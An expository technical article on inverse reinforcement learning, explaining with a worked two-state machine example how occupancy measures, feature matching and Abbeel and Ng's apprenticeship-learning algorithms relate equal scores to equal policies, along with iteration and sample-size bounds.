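# Inverse reinforcement learning: which rewards explain an expert, and whether an equal score means an equal policy

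## Rewards, policies and scores in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. An IRL method instead takes a record of an agent that already behaves well, called the expert, and looks for a reward function that would explain the record. Often the method also produces a second agent, called the learner, which is meant to do the same task as the expert.

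People use IRL when a task is easier to do than to specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. A driver weighs speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, neither believed he could write down the weights he gave these factors. The method also works at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, the largest published real-world application they know of.

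### A machine with two states

Most of the theory uses a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a start distribution over states, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t.

Suppose a machine is either worn or sound, and each day an operator either runs it or repairs it. The machine starts worn. Running a worn machine earns a reward of 1 and leaves it worn, while repairing it earns 0 and makes it sound from the next day on. Running a sound machine earns 2 and repairing it earns 0, and it stays sound either way. All transitions are deterministic, and the discount factor γ is 0.8.

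A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. It is stationary if it does not change over time. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted total reward from state s onward. An operator who always runs a sound machine collects 2 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.64 × 2 + … = 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. If the operator also repairs the machine whenever it is worn, the value of the worn state is 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the operator never repairs it, the worn state yields 1 a day forever, so its value is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

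The score J(π; r) of a policy π is its value averaged over the start distribution. The machine always starts worn, so the repairing policy scores 8 and the neglectful one scores 5. The imitation gap is the expert's score minus the learner's under the true reward, so it is 3 if the expert repairs and the learner does not. The notation includes r because the ranking of policies depends on the reward. If each repair lowered the reward by 4, the repairing policy would score only 4 and the neglectful one would still score 5.

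The same scores can also be computed from a policy's occupancy measure, which is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state. The table gives this measure for three policies, all of which run the machine whenever it is sound.

| Policy when the machine is worn | Worn, run | Worn, repair | Sound, run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
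| Always repair | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Repair with probability 1/4 | 1.875 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 6.875 |

To get the score, multiply each entry by its reward and add up:

J(π; r) = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a),

where μ is the occupancy measure and the sum runs over all states and actions. For the third policy this is 1.875 × 1 + 0.625 × 0 + 2.5 × 2 = 6.875. The score is therefore linear in the occupancy measure. It is not linear in the action probabilities. The third policy repairs a quarter of the time, yet a quarter of the way from 5 to 8 is only 5.75, because a single repair improves every later day.

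However, its occupancy measure is an exact weighted average of the other two, with weight 0.375 on "always run" and 0.625 on "always repair", and its score is the same weighted average of 5 and 8. An operator could get the same occupancy measure by drawing one of the two pure policies at random on the first morning, with those weights, and following it from then on. Abbeel and Ng build such mixed policies from the ones their algorithm finds.

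A list of numbers is an occupancy measure exactly when its entries are non-negative and, for each state, add up to the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow in from all states, including that state itself. For the worn machine under "always run", this gives 5 = 1 + 0.8 × 5. *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) gives this condition, called the Bellman flow constraint, and recovers a policy from an occupancy measure by dividing each entry by the total for its state. For the third policy, this gives a repair probability of 0.625/2.5 = 1/4. However, if a state has no mass, any action there is compatible with the occupancy measure, as *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) notes. Under "always run", the machine is never sound, so the occupancy measure gives no information about what the operator would do with a sound one.

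Abbeel and Ng use a shorter list. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. A policy's feature expectations are the expected discounted totals of those features, and its score is the weighted sum of these totals. For the machine, the features might be units of output and number of repairs. "Always repair" then has feature expectations of 8 and 1, and it scores 8 − c if output has weight 1 and repairs have weight −c.

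### The inverse problem and its two histories

In the forward problem, the MDP is fully known and the task is to find a policy. In the inverse problem, the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and expert's policy are known, but the reward is not. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, justify treating the policy and transition probabilities as known exactly when the record is long. If every action recurs in every state, the observed frequencies of actions converge to the policy, and the frequencies of next states converge to the transition probabilities. The assumption separates estimating these quantities, which more data will achieve, from determining which reward the expert has, which more data of the same kind cannot settle.

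Cao and colleagues trace that question to control theory, where Kalman asked in 1964 whether the coefficients of a quadratic cost function could be recovered from optimal behaviour. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s. Sargent, for instance, studied a dynamic version in 1978 using data on labour demand. Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 1998. According to Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), he had in mind computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand.

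In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them, two for a fully known policy and one for a finite set of observed trajectories. They named two uses, learning a skill from someone who has it and finding out what a natural system is optimising. They also found that a great many rewards fit the same policy, a difficulty researchers have worked on since.

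By then economists had been estimating such models for more than a decade under the name of dynamic discrete choice. John Rust's 1987 work extended Daniel McFadden's models of one-off choices to sequences of choices. In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a way to estimate the reward without re-solving the whole decision problem at every step of the search, and in 2002 Magnac and Thesmar studied what the data could identify. Rawat and John Rust describe how the economics and IRL literatures began separately and arrived at nearly the same mathematics. Economists mostly want to predict the effect of a change in government policy, such as taxes or regulations, while IRL researchers mostly want a machine that can do the task.

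### Performing, imitating and explaining

That difference matters to anyone judging a result, because "the method worked" can mean at least three things.

Success in inverse reinforcement learning can mean that the learner performs about as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng guarantee a learner whose score, under the expert's unknown reward, falls short of the expert's by at most a chosen ε. They say that their algorithm may never find that reward. That is enough for an engineer who wants a car driven well, provided the true reward is in, or close to, the set of rewards that the method allows for.

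A user may instead need the learner to act as the expert does. This is stricter than matching the expert's score, since different policies can earn the same score. It is the right requirement for a forecaster who wants to know which way a driver will turn, and for a designer whose system works among people who react to what it does. A learner can attempt this without inferring a reward. Behavioural cloning, for example, uses supervised learning to map states directly to actions. Rawat and Rust compare it with the "reduced-form" models of economics, which summarise behaviour without explaining it. Inferring a reward can still help with prediction, however. Ziebart and colleagues, in a study cited by Rawat and Rust, used IRL to predict the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers and got nearly 80% of the held-out paths right.

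The third aim is to recover what the expert wants. Cao and colleagues take their main reason for this from the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their decision rules when conditions change, so a model fitted to their old decisions misleads about the new ones. Suppose that spare parts get worse and a repair now succeeds only one time in five. Always repairing a worn machine then scores about 4.4, and never repairing still scores 5. A learner that has copied the expert's policy keeps repairing. An analyst who knows the reward can work out that the expert would stop once the success rate dropped below one in four. But the analyst needs the right reward. A reward that gave nothing for running a worn machine would explain the original repairs equally well, but would wrongly predict that the expert keeps repairing at any success rate above zero.

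Economists have this third aim whenever they evaluate a reform without a close precedent. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past data contain almost no direct evidence on the effects of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what car owners want and then computed how those owners would behave under other tax rates. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, adds the example of a health economist who wants to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit. This economist is trying to find the reward and does not need a learner to act on it.

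Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) argue in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that how much one needs to know about the reward depends on its intended use. They treat the data as a function f of the reward and the application as a function g. Two rewards that give the same f are indistinguishable, however much data one collects. The data suffice if any two such rewards also give the same g. In the machine example, let f be the optimal policy when repairs are reliable. If g is that same policy, the ambiguity does no harm. If g is the policy to follow when repairs often fail, the example above shows that f is not enough. I think this is the most useful of the three positions for a practitioner, because it replaces "is this the true reward?" with "do the data suffice for this use?", which one can sometimes answer.

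### Experts who do not always choose the best action

So far the expert has been a perfect optimiser. Real records rarely look like that: people in the same recorded state choose differently, and a model in which everyone takes the single best action gives those choices a probability of zero. Much of the later theory therefore assumes an entropy-regularised policy, which maximises reward plus λ times the randomness of its actions. Randomness means entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The policy that results is

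π(a|s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ].

Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a now plus the discounted value of what follows, and V(s) is the best attainable total from state s. Both include the bonus for randomness. The policy gives every action some probability and better actions more. The operator of the worn machine repairs about 56% of the time when λ = 1 and about 99.8% of the time when λ = 0.1. The policy approaches the ordinary optimum as λ shrinks towards zero.

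These lapses are informative for the inverse problem. The logarithm of the ratio between two action probabilities equals the difference between their Q values divided by λ, so an observer who knows λ can calculate how much better the operator finds repairing than the alternative. If the operator were a perfect optimiser, the observer would learn only that repairing is at least as good.

The economists' models give the same formula but assume that each person always takes the best action. The reward includes a private shock that the analyst cannot see, such as an urgent order that makes today a bad day for repairs. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and a scale that matches λ, the two models produce identical choice probabilities, so no one can tell them apart from records of states and actions. Rawat and Rust prefer the economic interpretation because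 they see no clear reason why a person should care about a policy's randomness for its own sake.

The Boltzmann-rational policy, which Skalse and colleagues treat separately, is easily confused with this one. It applies the same exponential to the ordinary optimal values, without the bonus. At λ = 1, it repairs the worn machine about 65% of the time instead of 56%. Someone who fits one model to data from the other will infer the wrong reward.

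### Conventions

Scores are discounted totals unless a finite horizon is stated, and the entries of an occupancy measure add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 for the machine. Many authors, including Kang, multiply by 1 − γ so that the entries add up to 1. This affects how to read an error bound, because a gap of 0.01 on the normalised scale is a gap in total reward of 0.05 when γ is 0.8 and of 1 when γ is 0.99. With a finite horizon of T steps, the occupancy measure has an entry for each state, action and step, which is the probability of being in that state and taking that action at that step.

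Rewards here depend on the state and the action. Abbeel and Ng use rewards that depend only on the state, and Skalse and colleagues also include the next state. If the transition probabilities are fixed, averaging a reward over next states leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, but the average changes when those probabilities do. Economists usually write β for the discount factor, while Skalse and colleagues use it for 1/λ.

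## Deciding what the learner must match

An instruction to "match the expert" can refer to the expert's score or to the expert's actions. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, treats these as separate problems. He notes that even the algorithms that learn by mimicking an expert are not designed to reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly, and he develops a different one for users who want the behaviour regardless of how much reward it earns. There are also useful requirements between these two. Five of them, from weakest to strongest, are:

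1. Equal score under one reward: J(π; r) is the same for the learner and the expert under a single reward r.
2. Equal score under a reward class: the two scores agree under every reward in a stated set, such as all weighted sums of some features.
3. Equal occupancy: the two policies have the same occupancy measure.
4. Equal policy in the visited states: the learner has the expert's action probabilities in every state that the expert reaches with positive probability.
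5. Equal policy in all states.

### What follows from what

A learner that matches the expert's policy in every state the expert visits has the same occupancy measure as the expert, even if their policies differ elsewhere. Both start from the same distribution over states and choose actions with the same probabilities in those states, so their next states also have the same distribution. The same argument applies at every later step, so the learner never reaches a state where it would act differently from the expert.

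Equal occupancy gives equal scores, because the score is the sum of μ(s, a) r(s, a) over states and actions. This holds for every reward that depends only on state and action. It may not hold for a reward that depends on history, such as a penalty for running the machine more than ten days in a row, unless the state includes a count of the days.

Matching the expert's expected total for every function in a class guarantees equal performance under the true reward only if the class contains that reward. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) builds its account of imitation on this condition. When it holds, the learner must perform as well as the expert, even if nobody knows which function is the true reward.

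Nearly equal occupancy measures also give nearly equal scores. If the absolute differences between the entries of two occupancy measures add up to ε, and every reward is between −1 and 1, the two scores differ by at most ε.

### From the occupancy measure back to the policy

Two policies have equal occupancy exactly when they score equally under every reward that depends on state and action. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, point to the rewards that show this, each of which is 1 for one action in one state and 0 for everything else. A policy's score under such a reward is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state, which is one entry of the occupancy measure. If two policies score equally under all such rewards, they agree in every entry. For the machine there are four of these rewards, but two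 are enough, because the scores for running a worn machine and for running a sound one determine the other two entries through the Bellman flow constraint.

For stationary policies, equal occupancy also implies equal policies in the visited states, because a policy's action probabilities are each action's share of the state's total:

π(a|s) = μ(s, a) / Σ_b μ(s, b).

Syed and colleagues prove that this division works for any non-negative list x that satisfies the flow constraint. The constraint sets the total for each state equal to the start probability plus γ times the inflow. Multiplying both sides by π(a|s), as computed from x, gives

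x(s, a) = π(a|s) × [start probability of s + γ × inflow to s].

For a given π, this is a linear system with one unknown per state–action pair, and it has only one solution because γ is below 1. The occupancy measure of π also solves it, so x must be that occupancy measure. With a finite horizon, the same division works separately at each step.

The formula fails in any state whose total is zero. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, quote the theorem as saying that only one policy has a given occupancy measure, which is true if the policy visits every state. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) first removes the states with zero occupancy, because any action will do there. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) give the most explicit version in *Matching Multiple Experts*. They prove that two policies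 with the same occupancy measure visit the same states and choose actions with the same probabilities in those states. The theorem does not restrict the policies in other states.

Some methods match only how often the learner is in each state and ignore its actions, which is a much weaker requirement. It guarantees an equal score only if the reward depends on the state alone. Suppose the expert repairs the worn machine and then runs it, while the learner keeps repairing it forever. Both have discounted visit totals of 1 in the worn state and 4 in the sound state, but the expert scores 8 and the learner 0. Bergerault and colleagues construct a three-state game with two players who share a reward. The learned policies visit every state exactly as often as the experts' policies, but the experts earn an average of 2/3 per step and the learners earn −1.

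### Equal scores from different actions

None of the weaker requirements implies the next stronger one, apart from the link between occupancy and policy. To see this for a single reward, suppose there is one decision with three possible actions, which pay 0, 0.5 and 1. The expert always takes the middle action. The learner tosses a coin between the other two. Both score 0.5, and they never take the same action. A reward that paid 1 for the middle action and nothing for the others would separate them completely, with scores of 1 and 0. (The example needs an expert who is not optimal. If the expert took the action worth 1, a learner could match that score only by doing the same.)

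Syed and colleagues gave a more realistic example using a driving simulator. One of their experts drove at top speed, hit another car about once a second and kept leaving the road. Under a reward for speed alone, this expert and a learner trained on its demonstrations both scored 10. Syed and colleagues also drew 10,000 random weightings of speed, collisions and staying on the road, over which the learner averaged 9.83 and the expert 8.25. Policies with the same occupancy measure would have tied under every weighting, so the learner must have driven differently.

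The learner can beat the expert because Syed and colleagues require only that it score at least as well under every reward in the class. Their class has non-negative weights, so extra speed never counts against a driver. If a class also contains the negative of each of its rewards, the learner must do at least as well as the expert under both r and −r, so their scores under r must be equal. Syed and colleagues suggest that a user who does not know which features are good can add the negative of every feature, but the learner can then no longer outperform the expert under any reward in the class. If the user adds the negative of only one feature, the learner must match the expert on that feature only. If the class contains all rewards of state and action, a learner that scores at least as well as the expert under every reward must have the same occupancy as the expert.

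A learner can match the expert's score under every reward in a class and still behave differently. Suppose a northern and a southern road lead to the same goal, and a driver reaches it in three steps on either road. The only feature is "goal reached". The expert always drives north and the learner always drives south. With γ = 0.8 and a weight of w on arriving, both score 0.8³w = 0.512w for any w. Both can be optimal, so assuming that the expert is competent does not determine its route. Someone who used the learner to forecast the expert's route would be wrong on every trip. If the expert drives north to avoid a school on the southern road, the true reward lies outside the class, and the learner scores lower than the expert under that reward.

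The grid experiment by Abbeel and Ng has the same ambiguity on a larger scale. The grid has 128 by 128 cells and 64 features, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells. Two policies that spend the same discounted time in each block score the same under every reward in the class, no matter which of a block's 256 cells they visit.

Ho and Ermon warn that a learner can do better than the expert on every reward function in a class and still not act like the expert if the class leaves out the expert's true objective. If the class includes the true objective, the learner also does better on that objective, but it may still behave differently. In the two-road example, the true reward may be just "goal reached", and the learner can still take the other road.

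One remedy is to enlarge the class until it contains every function of state and action. Ho and Ermon prove that an entropy-regularised IRL method with no restriction or penalty on the reward then reproduces the expert's occupancy measure exactly. They do not recommend this in practice, because in a large environment most state–action pairs never appear in the demonstrations. Their estimated occupancy is therefore zero, and an exact match would bar the learner from all of them, even though the expert might have visited some of them in a longer recording. Ho and Ermon instead penalise differences between the two occupancy measures. By contrast, a modest number of demonstrations is enough to estimate the totals for a short list of, say, 64 features, but matching those totals does not constrain the learner in any respect that the features do not measure.

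### States that the expert never enters

Suppose the expert never enters a state u. In u, the learner would take an action with reward −10, and the expert would take one with reward 0. As long as neither enters u, they have the same policy in the visited states, the same occupancy measure and the same score under every reward. Then the road surface deteriorates, and each trip begins with a 10% chance of slipping into u. The learner now loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 per trip on average, while the expert loses nothing. Demonstrations on the old road could not have revealed this difference, however many there were, because the expert never entered u.

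The learner can also reach such a state through its own mistakes. In LOOP, a small example from Swamy and colleagues, one error can take the learner to a state where it has seen no demonstrations and may keep making errors until the episode ends. What the learner would do in unvisited states therefore doesn't affect the score of a perfect match, but it can greatly affect the score of a near match. When several agents interact, a change in another agent's behaviour can also take the learner to an unvisited state.

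If the expert visits every state, matching its policy in the visited states means matching it everywhere. The expert does visit every state if the start distribution covers them all. An entropy-regularised expert also suffices for practical purposes, because its policy gives every action some probability and it therefore reaches every state that any policy could reach. But "visited" here means that the expert has a positive probability of reaching the state, and such a state may not appear in the data. With λ = 0.1, the operator of the worn machine fails to repair it about once in 500 decisions, so a record of 100 decisions has about an 18% chance of containing such a lapse. States that the expert reaches only through these lapses will be just as rare.

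To find out what the expert would do in u, someone has to start a demonstration there or ask the expert. Swamy and colleagues analyse methods in which the expert can be asked for an action in any state the learner reaches. The learner can instead infer a reward from the visited states and compute the best action in u, but this works only to the extent that the demonstrations determine the reward.

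Even a learner that chooses the same action as the expert in every state has learned only the expert's current policy, so it would keep repairing the worn machine after repairs became unreliable.

### One coin toss or many

The equivalence between occupancy and policy requires stationary policies, and some algorithms, including the one by Abbeel and Ng, output mixed policies. Suppose there is one state, two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and two steps without discounting. One agent tosses a coin at the start to choose an action and takes it twice. Another tosses a coin at each step. Both take each action with probability 1/2 at each step, so they have the same occupancy measure and the same mean return of 1. But the first agent's return is either 0 or 2, with a variance of 1. The second agent's return is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, with a variance of 0.5.

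The worn machine shows how much this can matter to a user. An operator who randomly picks one of the two pure policies on the first morning scores the same as one who repairs with probability 1/4 each day. But 37.5% of machines stay worn forever under the mixed policy, while every machine is eventually repaired under the stationary one. The variance of the return is about 2.1 under the mixed policy and 0.8 under the stationary policy.

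A mixed policy can be converted into a stationary one with the same score. Syed and colleagues average the occupancy measures of the component policies, using the mixing weights, and then divide each entry by its state's total. This requires the occupancy measure of every component. Averaging the action probabilities directly is wrong because it can change the score. For the machine, it would produce a 62.5% chance of repair each day and a score of about 7.68, which in this example is better than the score the algorithm matched.

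The expert's policy may also be a mixture. If several people supply the demonstrations and each follows a fixed policy, the pooled data look as if one policy were drawn at random at the start of each episode. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that a single stationary policy can reproduce the occupancy measure of such a mixture, or of any other policy that depends on history within an episode, as long as γ is below 1. In each state, the stationary policy takes each action as often as the demonstrators do on average, weighted by how much time each of them spends there, so it may not match any individual demonstrator's behavior. The result does not cover an expert who learns from one episode to the next, because that expert has no constant occupancy measure.

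Laroche and colleagues give an example in which the order of the actions is lost. An agent has one state and two actions, "continue" and "stop", and it always continues a set number of times before stopping. Say it continues twice and stops on the third step, with γ = 0.8. Its occupancy measure is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 for continuing and 0.64 for stopping. The stationary policy with the same occupancy measure stops with probability 0.64/2.44, or about 26%, at every step. The original agent's episodes always last three steps, while the stationary policy's last 3.8 steps on average and about a quarter of them end on the first step. Changing the discount factor γ also changes the stationary policy.

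If the spread of outcomes matters, it needs its own requirement. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) require the learner to match the expert's whole distribution of returns, because human experts in fields such as finance or driving may accept a lower average return for less risk. They measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, the area between the two cumulative distribution curves, which is 0.5 for the two coin-tossing agents. If the distance is at most ε, the mean returns differ by at most ε, and the averages over the worst 10% of outcomes differ by at most 10ε. They use this distance because a stricter one, total variation, can require a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the horizon.

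A policy that depends only on the current state and the time may fail to meet this requirement. Lazzati and Metelli construct a three-step problem, with rewards between 0 and 1, in which every such policy is at least 0.5 away from an expert who uses the history. If the reward is known, the learner does not need the full history, only the state, the time and the total reward collected so far. In the coin-tossing example, a learner that tosses once and then takes the rewarded action again only if it has already collected 1 reproduces the first agent's returns exactly. Lazzati and Metelli limit the number of possible totals by rounding each reward to a multiple of θ. This adds an error of at most θ times the number of steps, or 0.1 for ten steps and θ = 0.01.

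This problem does not arise when both policies are stationary. Two stationary policies with the same occupancy measure choose actions with the same probabilities in every state they visit, so they produce the same sequences of states and actions with the same probabilities. Variance needs a separate check only when the learner or the expert picks a policy at random or bases its actions on what happened earlier.

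### Choosing a requirement

The choice depends on what the learner is for. An equal score under the class is enough for an engineer who trusts a feature list and will use the learner where the expert worked. Requiring a closer match would require more data and might rule out a learner that improves on the expert. A forecaster needs the learner to match the expert's policy in the visited states, and anyone who expects the environment to change has to consider the other states too. The evidence should fit the choice. For example, comparing two average scores under a hand-written reward supports only the first row of this table.

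| Requirement | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Equal score under one reward | The same expected total of that reward | The score under any other reward, and the actions |
| Equal score under a reward class | The same score under the true reward, if the class contains it | Any behaviour that the class does not measure, and the true score if the true reward lies outside the class |
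| Equal occupancy | The same score under every reward of state and action; for stationary policies, also the same policy in the visited states | Actions in unvisited states; for mixed or history-dependent policies, also the order of actions and the spread of returns |
| Equal policy in the visited states | The same sequences of states and actions with the same probabilities, as long as the environment stays the same | Actions in any state that the learner reaches only after a mistake or a change in the environment |
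| Equal policy in all states | The expert's present policy from any starting point and under any transition probabilities | How the expert would revise that policy if conditions changed |

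## Matching the expert's score when the reward is unknown

Abbeel and Ng's method guarantees a score close to the expert's under every reward that is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of k numbers between 0 and 1 that describes the state, and w is an unknown list of k weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, so every reward lies between −1 and 1. The features may also depend on the action. The expert doesn't have to be optimal, but the method needs some way to compute the best policy for any given reward, which in practice means known transition probabilities or a simulator.

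### From close features to close scores

A policy's score is w·μ(π), where μ(π) is its list of feature expectations. Write μ_E for the expert's list, and suppose that the Euclidean distance between the two lists is at most ε. Then, for every admissible w,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 × ε = ε.

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the Euclidean length of w is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most 1. Both hold for any such w, so a learner that matches the expert's features does not need to know the reward. Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the guarantee is two-sided, so the learner's score cannot be much lower or much higher than the expert's.

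Brown and Niekum (2017) give a tighter bound in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The score gap is at most the largest mismatch in any single feature, because the worst possible w puts all its weight on that feature. If ten features are each off by 0.3, the Euclidean distance is 0.95, but the scores differ by at most 0.3.

### Two ways to find the policy

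Abbeel and Ng estimate μ_E by adding up the discounted features along each of m demonstrated trajectories and averaging the totals. Real trajectories end, but discounting keeps the effect of the missing steps small. With γ = 0.9, cutting each trajectory off after 44 steps changes any feature total by less than 0.1.

Their max-margin algorithm then builds up a list of policies:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
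2. Find the w, of Euclidean length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2, the inverse reinforcement learning step, is the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to separate two groups of points. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes w as a classifier that separates the expert from all the policies found so far. Step 4 finds the policy that scores highest under this classifier. Alternating between these steps resembles a game against an adversary who chooses the reward.

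When the algorithm stops, the list contains, for every admissible w, at least one policy that scores within ε of the expert or better, but which policy that is depends on w. A designer can inspect the policies and choose one, and Abbeel and Ng show that k + 1 candidates are always enough. Alternatively, the designer can compute the weighted average of the policies' feature expectations closest to μ_E. The mixed policy with those weights has feature expectations within ε of the expert's, so the inequality above applies to it.

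The projection algorithm avoids the optimisation in step 2. It keeps a single point, which starts at the first policy's feature expectations, and sets w to μ_E minus this point. It then computes the optimal policy for that w and moves the point to the place nearest μ_E on the line from the current point to the new policy's feature expectations. It repeats this until the point is within ε of μ_E.

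The machine from the opening section has two features here, one for running it while worn and one for running it while sound. The expert repairs a worn machine with probability 1/4, so its feature expectations are 1.875 and 2.5. If the algorithm starts with "always run", whose feature expectations are 5 and 0, subtracting these from the expert's gives w = (−3.125, 2.5). The optimal policy for that reward is "always repair", with feature expectations 0 and 4. The expert's point lies on the line between the two policies, 62.5% of the way from "always run" to "always repair", so the algorithm stops and returns the same mixed policy as in the opening section. That policy scores 6.875, the same as the expert.

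The algorithm constructed only one reward here, and it penalises running a worn machine, whereas the true reward for doing so is 1. Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that their guarantees depend on matching the feature expectations, "not on recovering the true underlying reward function," so the final w is not an estimate of what the expert values. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, presents matching feature expectations as the practical reformulation of the whole problem. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a reward that reproduces the routes people take today may still give wrong predictions about the effect of a toll or a road closure.

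### How many iterations

Abbeel and Ng prove that both algorithms stop after at most a number of iterations of order

k/((1−γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1−γ)ε)).

The proof shows that each iteration shrinks the distance to μ_E by at least a fixed factor until it reaches ε. For k = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the explicit version of the bound is about 6,900 iterations, each of which requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. Abbeel and Ng ran 30 iterations in their driving experiments.

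Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, explain the projection algorithm as a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a general optimisation method from 1956. The feature expectations of all mixed policies form a polytope, a many-sided solid whose corners come from deterministic policies. The algorithm looks for the point in this polytope nearest to μ_E. Listing the corners is impractical, because there can be as many as |A|^|S| for |A| actions and |S| states, but finding the corner farthest in a given direction is an ordinary planning problem. Known results for the Frank–Wolfe method remove the logarithm from the bound.

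Zahavy and colleagues also add "away steps", which take weight off policies that the algorithm added early and that are no longer needed. With these steps the error shrinks geometrically, so the number of iterations grows only with log(1/ε). The rate depends on the shape of the polytope. Zahavy and colleagues leave open how to bound it from the decision problem, so a user cannot use the result to calculate the number of iterations in advance. In their experiments on a small grid and a driving simulator, the version with away steps converged faster.

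Their geometric account also covers the case where an estimate of μ_E lies outside the polytope, which can happen in practice. For example, if repairs succeed half the time but every recorded repair happened to succeed on the first attempt, no policy can match the recorded average. The algorithm must then keep its mixing weights between 0 and 1, and it approaches the achievable point nearest the estimate.

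### How many demonstrations

For the learner to score within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, Abbeel and Ng prove that it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

trajectories. The derivation splits the error in half, with ε/2 for the algorithm and ε/2 for the estimate of μ_E. To keep the estimate within ε/2 in Euclidean distance, each feature total must be accurate to ε/(2√k). Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of m bounded quantities misses its mean by a given amount, and adding up this chance over the k features gives the formula.

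With k = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 20/0.01 = 2,000 and the logarithm is ln 400 ≈ 5.99, so m is about 12,000. Scores in this problem lie between −10 and 10, so an ε of 1 is a fairly loose target.

Syed and Schapire prove a bound without the factor k, m ≥ 2/(ε′(1−γ))² × ln(2k/δ), where ε′ is ε/3 if there are no other sources of error. They proved it for their own algorithm and believed it also held for the projection algorithm. Brown and Niekum use it for both algorithms. The bound doesn't need the factor k because the score gap depends on the largest mismatch in a single feature, so the accuracy needed for each feature doesn't depend on the number of features. The table compares the two bounds for δ = 0.05.

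| Features | γ | ε | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 12,000 | 10,800 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1 | 166,000 | 14,900 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 48,000 | 43,100 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.2 million | 1.1 million |
| 10 | 0.99 | 10 | 12,000 | 10,800 |

The last two rows differ only in ε. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible score is 100 instead of 10, so ε = 10 gives the same relative accuracy as ε = 1 in the first row.

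Halving ε quadruples the number of demonstrations under either bound. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) proves that, for methods that learn from features alone, some problems require an expert dataset that grows as 1/((1−γ)²ε²), even if the learner knows the transition probabilities. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, as the usual rate at which the score gap shrinks.

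### Why practice often needs fewer

The number of trajectories given by Hoeffding's inequality is enough even if the feature totals vary as much as their range permits. A total between 0 and 10 can have a standard deviation of up to 5. If an expert's totals have a standard deviation of 0.5, roughly a hundredth as many trajectories give the same accuracy. If the expert always repairs a worn machine and nothing in the environment is random, a single trajectory gives the feature expectations exactly, apart from the error caused by cutting the trajectory short.

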